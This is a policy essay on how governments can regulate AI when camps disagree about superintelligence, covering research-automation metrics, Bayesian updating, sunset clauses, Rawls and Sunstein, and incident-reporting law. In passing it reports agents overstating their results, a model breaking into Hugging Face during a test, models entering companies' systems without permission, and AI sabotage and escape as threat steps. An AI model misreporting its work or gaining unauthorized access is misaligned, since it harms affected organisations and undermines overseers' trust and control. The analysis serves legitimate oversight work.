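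Evidence from inside AI companies can't settle that second dispute. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests measuring the pace of physical technology instead, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress at the old rate these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. A government could start recording the old rate now.

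### Indicators of automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it.

| Metric | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether AI progress is speeding up | Companies may have to train and test extra models |
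| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over, and how much checking people still do | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-produced research, sorted by how closely people checked it | Whether mistakes get past human review | Companies need a system for tagging and tracing the work |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Whether AI needs closer supervision | Companies must define such attempts and be able to detect them |
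| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices also affect it |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | How much control people have handed over | Every team must keep its list current |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly. They think governments should set up confidential reporting for some metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Records of defects and sabotage would be worth collecting even if research never sped up, because a company that relies on faulty code has a problem either way.

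Surveys of a company's own staff are easy to run but give weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey the company cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in estimating such things accurately.

A government also needs evidence about the effects of its own rules. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to models of that class for experiments and training fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that researchers moved other models' work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator who looked only at Astra would have greatly overestimated how much the restriction slowed research overall.

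### How each camp reads the same results

A follow-up post in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

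Someone who expects fast progress will notice that the success rate doubled in seven months. A skeptic can answer that the agents do best at narrow tasks, and that people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks (four to eight hours) that agents completed successfully between January and July. Both readings are reasonable. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work almost instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of

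$$\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

Automating half the work makes it go twice as fast, automating 80% five times as fast, and automating 95% twenty times as fast. The two camps can therefore agree about today's success rates and still disagree greatly about the outcome, because it depends on the last few tasks.

Tests of open-ended research so far support the skeptics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best result was 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Such tests need a discovery too recent for the model to have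 learned about it.

The AI-written papers that reviewers rejected for Kapoor and colleagues come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human scientists had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, and those scientists judged the results. The group plans to repeat such tests regularly with better models. Someone who expects fast progress can reasonably reply that two papers are a small sample and the next models may succeed, but should then be willing to give a date by which they expect that success.

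Interpretations differ most over METR's study of Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but didn't take part in the study, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power hasn't sped up. If labor and computing matter equally in research, output grows only with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

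Narayanan, writing about Anthropic's own data on automation, thinks each step in that kind of argument can fail. A company may hand a task to AI without automating the whole process, and automating the process may not speed up progress. He cites software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release products somewhat faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also points out that METR published its report shortly before Anthropic was due to list its shares, and describes the report as commissioned. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

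*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern at a July 2025 workshop. When current models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some participants saw limited intelligence, while others saw poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Both groups' assumptions let them explain why events would return to the path they expected.

### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

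Suppose an observation is three times as likely if the transformative view is right as it is if the skeptical view is right. If $p$ is the probability that someone gives the transformative view beforehand, the probability afterwards, $p'$, follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 3 \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Someone who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. The observation raises these to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Each further independent observation of the same strength triples the odds again.

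| Observations | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| One | 14% | 75% |
| Two | 32% | 90% |
| Three | 59% | 96% |
| Four | 81% | 99% |

After four observations, the skeptic is more confident than the believer was after one. In the illustrative loss table, the triggered rule beats reporting alone above 5.4% confidence, and a halt beats the triggered rule above 60%. The skeptic would therefore accept the triggered rule after one observation but support a halt only after four.

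The observations have to be independent, though. Four famous proofs may all reflect the same skill at solving problems whose answers a computer can check. If the first proof established that skill, the other three add little evidence, and the skeptic should stay close to 14%.

Real disputes persist mainly because the sides disagree about the factor of three. Suppose the skeptic thinks each observation is only 1.2 times as likely under the transformative view. Four observations then raise the skeptic's probability from 5% to only 10%, while the believer, who still uses a factor of three, goes from 50% to 99%. Both have updated correctly given their own assumptions, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 89.

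In the pilot survey, for example, success at month-long projects multiplies the superforecasters' odds of a threefold speedup by 2.5 and the experts' by only 1.03, if each group's medians are treated as one person's beliefs. The experts may already have expected the success, in which case they would learn almost nothing from it.

### Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean

People can choose a convenient factor for updating their odds after they see a result. This is harder to do beforehand, because the estimates that set the factor for a success also set it for a failure. Suppose the question is whether, before the end of 2027, expert reviewers will accept a paper written entirely by AI. The believer puts the chance at 90% if the transformative view is right and 30% if it is wrong, a ratio of three. The skeptic puts it at 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2.

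If no such paper appears, the believer's odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.7, which lowers the probability from 50% to 12.5%. The skeptic's probability falls only from 5% to 4%. Anyone who would count success as strong evidence for a forecast therefore has to count failure as strong evidence against it. A law could require an expert panel to publish such estimates before each review and to explain any departure from them afterwards.

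Some forecasters already make usable predictions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, both should become more skeptical, and Kokotajlo should change his view much more than Erdil.

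The terms need to be defined with equal care. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. No company will run that experiment, but one could leave a single project entirely to agents for a month and compare the results. Narayanan also thinks humans could lose control at the point where AI improves itself without people, and that this closed loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. Evidence of such a loop would therefore worry both camps.

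Anthropic has already tried setting a threshold in advance. Its July 2026 policy set it at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's study shows that it already had.

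METR's main estimate of the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under the illustrative waiting rule, an estimate of 1.9 would leave the wait at 14 days, although much of the interval lies above the limit of two. To prevent disputes, a law therefore has to name who makes the estimate and whether the middle or the upper end of the range counts.

### Expiry dates and lobbying

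An expiry date reassures skeptics because a mistaken rule ends unless its supporters make the case for it again. But it also makes the rule easier for opponents to defeat. A company needs a majority to repeal a permanent rule it dislikes, but only has to delay the renewal vote on one that is about to expire.

Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each extension gave companies a reason to lobby. A useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had support in both parties but lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 because of a government shutdown.

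A rule with a shorter term is more likely to lapse because it must be renewed more often. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, a rule that expires every two years needs four renewals to last ten years, and its chance of lasting that long is about 41%. A rule with a five-year term needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80%.

A better design would extend the rule automatically, six months at a time, while an agreed indicator stays above its limit. The rule would still expire if AI progress stayed ordinary, as skeptics want, but opponents couldn't end it by delaying renewal just as the evidence against their position grew. Lobbyists would then focus on the indicator, which is another reason to have more than one evaluator estimate it.

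### Reviews of a fast technology

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The limit for lead nevertheless stayed the same from 1978 until 2008, when the agency cut it by 90%. Even a much shorter delay would leave an AI regulator overseeing systems that were no longer in use. The length of tasks that AI models can handle is doubling every three to four months, so even an annual review held on time would find models that could handle tasks 8 to 16 times as long as at the previous review.

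Forecasting doesn't remove the problem. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a model released weeks later had already reached about 12 hours on the same measure. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks left to test the model on.

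Fixed review dates therefore work best as a minimum. A plan can also require a review within weeks if a serious incident occurs, a limit is crossed, or every new model passes a given test. Officials would have to act on rough estimates, so their first response should be easily reversible, such as requiring more frequent reporting.

### Evidence that comes too late

Toner and colleagues picture AI research as a ladder that runs from writing code, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy. AI can fully automate the field only after reaching the top rung, but the most informative evidence, data about the top rungs, may be scarce until shortly before that happens. As a partial substitute, they suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next.

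The skeptic in the table would need four strong observations to reach 60%. Waiting for them would take two years if they came six months apart, but Cotra's simple extrapolation leaves less than one year. Acting on the first observation, however, would impose a halt and its drawbacks based on a 14% chance.

A triggered rule shortens the delay, because officials only need to find that the indicator has crossed its limit. It is a weaker safeguard if progress is extremely fast, since that finding takes time and a company can challenge it in court.

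The officials also need to see the evidence. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A standing duty to show regulators the unredacted figures in confidence would be quicker and would protect Anthropic's methods from competitors, which was the company's stated reason for the redactions.

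## Justifying rules to people with opposite forecasts

A rule that changes with the evidence still applies to people who currently reject its premises. If the triggered rule from the illustrative example became law, a company whose managers think superintelligence is impossible would have to pay for the tests or face a fine. The managers could reasonably ask what entitles a government to make them act on somebody else's forecast.

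Political philosophers have long worked on a similar problem, which is how a government can justify its laws to citizens with incompatible religions and moral views. Their answers differ mainly in how much citizens must agree on besides the law itself.

### Support that survives a change of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) distinguishes a principled agreement from a truce, or modus vivendi. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once either side was strong enough to suppress the other. In an overlapping consensus, people with different doctrines support the same principles on moral grounds, and they keep supporting them even if their own side becomes dominant. Rawls's example of such a consensus includes a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower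 of Kant or Mill, and someone who accepts the political principles without deriving them from any wider doctrine.

Rawls meant this test for a society's basic institutions, but it is useful for ordinary laws too. Suppose a skeptic supports incident reporting only because it reduces the pressure on Congress to require licenses. That skeptic will vote to repeal the law as soon as the licensing bill fails. Another skeptic supports it because the reports help hospitals protect their computers, and would keep it even if skeptics held a large majority. A campaigner for a halt would probably keep it as well, because a halt would be hard to enforce without reports.

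An AI law is secure only if each side would keep it even if that side won an election or its forecast proved wrong. Someone who supports a rule purely as preparation for superintelligence has no reason to keep it if superintelligence turns out to be unachievable, even if their support was principled.

### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two ways people can settle a matter without agreeing on the theory behind it. They can agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, and argue later about what it means. Or they can agree on a particular practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, people who want to protect an endangered species needn't decide whether it matters for its own sake or because it might yield a medicine.

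In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy. They saw a loose split between researchers who worried about present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more advanced systems. They argued that the two groups could set their disagreement aside when it was unlikely to be resolved soon and they shared an urgent practical problem. They suggested cooperating on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One group might want publication norms to prevent fraud, and the other to stop dangerous future systems from spreading.

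Stix and Maas thought a divided field would have less influence. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with an exaggerated, distorted picture of the field. By contrast, the experts who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals, which helped lead to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and the treaty had many other causes.

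They also explained how such agreements fail. Because the parties haven't worked out the reasons for an agreement, they don't know its limits, and it may collapse when the technology changes. An early deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute without committing anyone to anything. An abstract formula may suit a constitution that judges will interpret for generations, but a company needs to know what to report and when. The 2025 joint essay avoided some of these problems by listing specific measures and making clear when its agreement was strongest.

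Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, doubt that people focused on extinction and people focused on present harms can cooperate while the first group multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the value of countless future lives. They argue that this method will always rank extinction above present harms, so it is designed to override the other side's. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that rejects superintelligence as the focus of AI policy. Their objection is a serious obstacle when the two sides compete for the same money. It matters less for a reporting law, because a report that helps a hospital can also serve as a warning about more dangerous systems. But the two sides would compete again when an agency had to decide which reports to investigate first.

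### Different reasons for the same law

Rawls wanted citizens to justify their basic institutions to each other with reasons that everybody could accept. "Convergence" theorists drop that requirement. In the philosopher Gerald Gaus's version, a law is legitimate if each person, reasoning from their own values and beliefs, has enough reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends this approach while acknowledging that most political liberals reject it.

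Going by the earlier loss table, the standard would permit reporting or the triggered rule, because someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% both have reason to prefer either one to no law. It would rule out a halt, which the skeptic has no reason to accept. A vote could then decide between the two permitted policies.

This standard lets a single skeptic block a rule that everyone else wants. If the triggered rule's tests raised too many false alarms, the person at 1% would prefer no law and could block the rule. The standard also makes having no law the default, which favors skeptics. Someone who thinks AI companies are already endangering others will not accept that default as neutral.

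Convergence requires only that people want the same law, so it also allows spurious agreements like the one about Mongin's bridge. Another difficulty, raised in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement*, is that people can disagree about whether a law meets the standard. To avoid complying, an AI company could claim that a law doesn't benefit it, and outsiders can't easily tell what its managers really expect.

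### When the dispute is about facts

These theories deal mainly with values. No observation is likely to end a religious dispute, whereas a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 will prove right or wrong. Some philosophers, including Harry Brighouse, therefore think a government must avoid controversial moral premises but may rely on controversial factual ones. People can usually revise a factual belief without changing who they are. Others add that experts can settle factual disputes but not moral ones.

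A government can't simply defer to experts on whether superintelligence is achievable, because the experts disagree too. Some people have also built careers, companies and friendships around one forecast, so giving it up would be much harder for them than correcting an ordinary mistake.

Rawls would let citizens appeal to common sense and uncontroversial science, but *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out that he never explains when science is controversial. A strict reading would exclude both forecasts about superintelligence. It might even prevent a government from relying on climate science while enough citizens doubt it, a puzzle that *Should Liberal Communities Respect Bad Believers* (2024) describes.

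*Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* (Bellolio, 2019) suggests a less demanding test, which excludes only claims that reject established scientific facts. Biologists disagree, for example, about whether animals have evolved to sacrifice themselves for their group, but people may still use either view in a public argument. Under this test, a legislator may cite either forecast of AI but may not present it as settled. A claim that AI can't find serious software flaws would be excluded, because AI has found thousands. Legislators could state in a preamble that published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, which people in both camps can accept as true.

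People who lose a vote about a forecast can fairly ask for a review date and a condition for repeal, because later evidence may show the winners that they were wrong. People who lose a vote about religion can't expect that. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021) discusses what a democracy should do when sincere and well-informed citizens reject the science behind a law. In AI policy, a government can offer these citizens access to the evidence and a rule that ends if they turn out to be right. That won't satisfy everybody, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as Lifland and Amodei do.

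### Who has to prove what

While the evidence is incomplete, somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and environmental law offers several models for deciding who. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a 2003 article by Sunstein, quotes versions of the precautionary principle that differ greatly in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The regulator still has to show that the threat exists and the measure is worth its cost. In a stronger version, an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand its possible harms, which puts the burden on whoever wants to act.

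In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible but argues that a strong one would forbid almost everything, including regulation, since regulations create risks too. A halt to AI development, for instance, could delay a medicine.

The burden of proof should also rise with the cost of the rule. Suppose a legislature demanded proof that superintelligence was more likely than not before it passed anything stricter than reporting. If the true probability were 30%, it would reject the triggered rule and accept an expected loss of 31.1 instead of 22. If it instead imposed a halt until developers proved superintelligence impossible, and the true probability were 10%, the expected loss would be 39, compared with 14 for the triggered rule. The legislature would do better to use the break-even probabilities, 5.4% for the triggered rule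 and 60% for a halt, because supporters of the more expensive policy would then have to prove more.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading a court. The distinction is useful for AI policy because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. A law could require them to produce test results and incident logs, and require the government to show that this evidence justifies a costly restriction. If a developer withheld evidence on a point, a court could presume that the government was right about it.

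### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who wants unusual powers over AI needs a strong justification. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They don't rule out precaution, but they ask whether something less restrictive would work.

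Encryption is one of their precedents. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

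The table applies the marks to four measures discussed earlier.

| Measure | Acts on anticipated harm? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring reports of break-ins by AI | No | No | No |
| A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders | Yes | Yes, honest suppliers and customers | No |
| The June export order on Claude Fable 5 | Mostly | Yes, every user | Largely, since officials acted alone |
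| A halt passed by Congress | Yes | Yes, many developers and users | No |

DNA screening and a halt get the same marks, but a halt would impose a vastly greater burden, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening. Legislators therefore have to consider the size of the burden as well as the number of marks. Screening places very little burden on an honest customer.

The second mark fits misuse better than accidents. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer only made the tool. But when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, no criminal was involved and OpenAI was the party most directly responsible, so rules on how companies run such tests restrict the people who create the danger.

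People who expect superintelligence object to the first mark because some harms can't be demonstrated in advance. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, the demonstration would be the catastrophe. This is a good reason not to wait for proof of the final harm. But on its own, the argument would justify acting on any disaster anyone can describe, including disasters that regulation might cause.

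A more workable standard is to ask for evidence of each step leading to the harm. By December 2026, a model had taken over a hardened test network unaided, and several models had entered real companies' systems without permission. There was much less evidence of later steps, such as a model keeping itself running for months outside its developer's control. Evidence of the early steps is enough to justify stricter security for tests, but the case for a halt depends on evidence of the later ones.

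### Precaution against catastrophe

Sunstein rejects strong precaution as a general rule, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues that governments should take precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm of a catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Regulators may also be unable to assign probabilities at all, a reason that fits AI policy well.

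*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood. This means accepting some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Suppose that delaying the publication of a model's weights for six months does 3 points of harm, and that tests during those months have a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would do 100 points of harm if the weights were public. The delay then prevents 5 points of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. If a competitor is likely to publish a similar model anyway, and the delay would prevent only half of the harm, it prevents 2.5 points on average and isn't worthwhile.

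However, "irreversible" can mean different things. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backward. The death of a patient waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped discover is irreversible too. Sunstein therefore separates the value of keeping options open from the uniqueness of some losses. Publishing a model's weights closes an option, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Human extinction would close options and also be a unique loss. Believers in superintelligence who call a danger "irreversible" should specify which meaning they intend.

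Critics of catastrophic precaution disagree with one another. Loi and colleagues think that estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgments that look like measurements, so calculating with them gives false precision. A review in the magazine America objects that Sunstein would limit precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution and treats the public's other fears as irrational. An AI policy built only on catastrophic precaution would similarly offer nothing to victims of ordinary fraud.

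The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* defends precaution as common sense, like walking around a dark pool that might be quicksand, as long as the detour isn't life-threatening. Slowing AI could also lead to deaths, and skeptics and believers disagree about how serious that danger is. The catastrophic principle also needs a minimum probability. Without one, a government would have to take precautions against every possible disaster, however unlikely.

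### One law with three purposes

The reasons a legislature writes into a law can affect how the law is applied. Judges often consult a statement of purpose when the rest of the text is unclear, though it can't override clear wording. The table gives three hypothetical statements of purpose for a law that requires developers to report any "serious incident".

| Basis | Stated purpose | If AI stays normal | If superintelligence comes |
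|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | To warn the government that developers may be losing control of AI that exceeds human ability | The law loses its reason, and opponents can demand repeal | The purpose still makes sense |
| Present harms | To reduce the injuries and financial losses that AI systems cause today | The purpose still makes sense | Officials have little reason to examine dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet |
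| Neutral | To inform the government when an AI system causes serious harm, or exceeds its authorized limits in a way that could have caused it, so that others can prevent a repeat | The purpose still makes sense | The purpose still makes sense |

Only the neutral purpose still holds whichever forecast turns out to be wrong, but it could leave out incidents that one camp cares about. Here is how a judge might use each version to decide whether an incident is "serious".

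| Event | Superintelligence purpose | Present-harms purpose | Neutral purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into a company and damages nothing | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably |
| Criminals use a chatbot to steal thousands of pensioners' savings | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model takes over most of its developer's AI research, as instructed | Probably | No | No |
| An AI agent makes thousands of small billing errors | No | Probably | Probably not |

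The neutral version handles the break-in best, but it leaves out the report on automated research, which may be the warning that people who expect superintelligence want most. It also leaves out billing errors, which matter to people concerned about present harms and could add up to a lot of money. The legislature could cover both with separate duties, each with its own stated reason.

The legislature could also list both reasons in the purpose clause and make either one sufficient. This is closer to convergence than the neutral version, which is closer to Rawls. If one forecast failed, the other reason would still support the rule. Listing both would also put the disagreement on record, so nobody could later claim that the legislature had endorsed a single forecast.

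Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that metaphors distort how people understand AI and misdirect the law, and criticizes descriptions of the Hugging Face break-in as "rogue agency". A law can instead refer to an AI system that gained access to computers without authorization, which covers the same event without implying that the system has a will. The word "superintelligence" is especially risky in a US statute because the administration uses it more broadly, and a judge might have to decide whether the law covers every advanced model or only those that exceed the best humans.

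### What neutral wording leaves to officials

Neutral wording can also hide a forecast. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with injustice. They conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy.

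Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in laws and policies. The limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a 2023 US executive order rests on the assumption that more computing brings more capability and therefore more danger, though the number looks neutral. They read only one text from each group and don't trace how these ideas reached officials, so their evidence of influence is weak. Still, anyone can check this assumption, and more efficient training methods are already making it less accurate.

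The neutral purpose above still depends on a forecast, because officials must judge what an incident "could have caused". Suppose the regulator requires a report whenever an incident had at least a 1-in-100 chance of causing serious harm. After a break-in that damages nothing, an official who expects AI to stay normal estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, while a colleague who expects superintelligence estimates it at 1 in 20. Only the colleague would demand a report, even though both have read the same law and the same logs. Rawls anticipated this problem when he wrote that agreement on principles is worthless without agreed rules for assessing evidence.

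A new administration could therefore reverse the law's effect without amending it. It could appoint officials who consider near misses trivial, or move the staff who read the reports to other work. People who supported the law as an early warning might not notice until a warning failed to arrive. Officials with the opposite forecast could demand a report on every minor fault, and skeptics who had agreed to the law would find it much more burdensome than they expected.

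Legislators can limit this by listing events that companies must report whatever anyone thinks of the danger, as US aviation rules do. They can also set rules for doubtful cases, for example by requiring companies to report when in doubt but not fining those that reasonably judged an incident to be minor. Such details force the two camps to have the argument that neutral wording let them avoid, and some bills would lose votes. Supporters would then have to choose between a precise bill that might fail and a vague law that the next officials could ignore.
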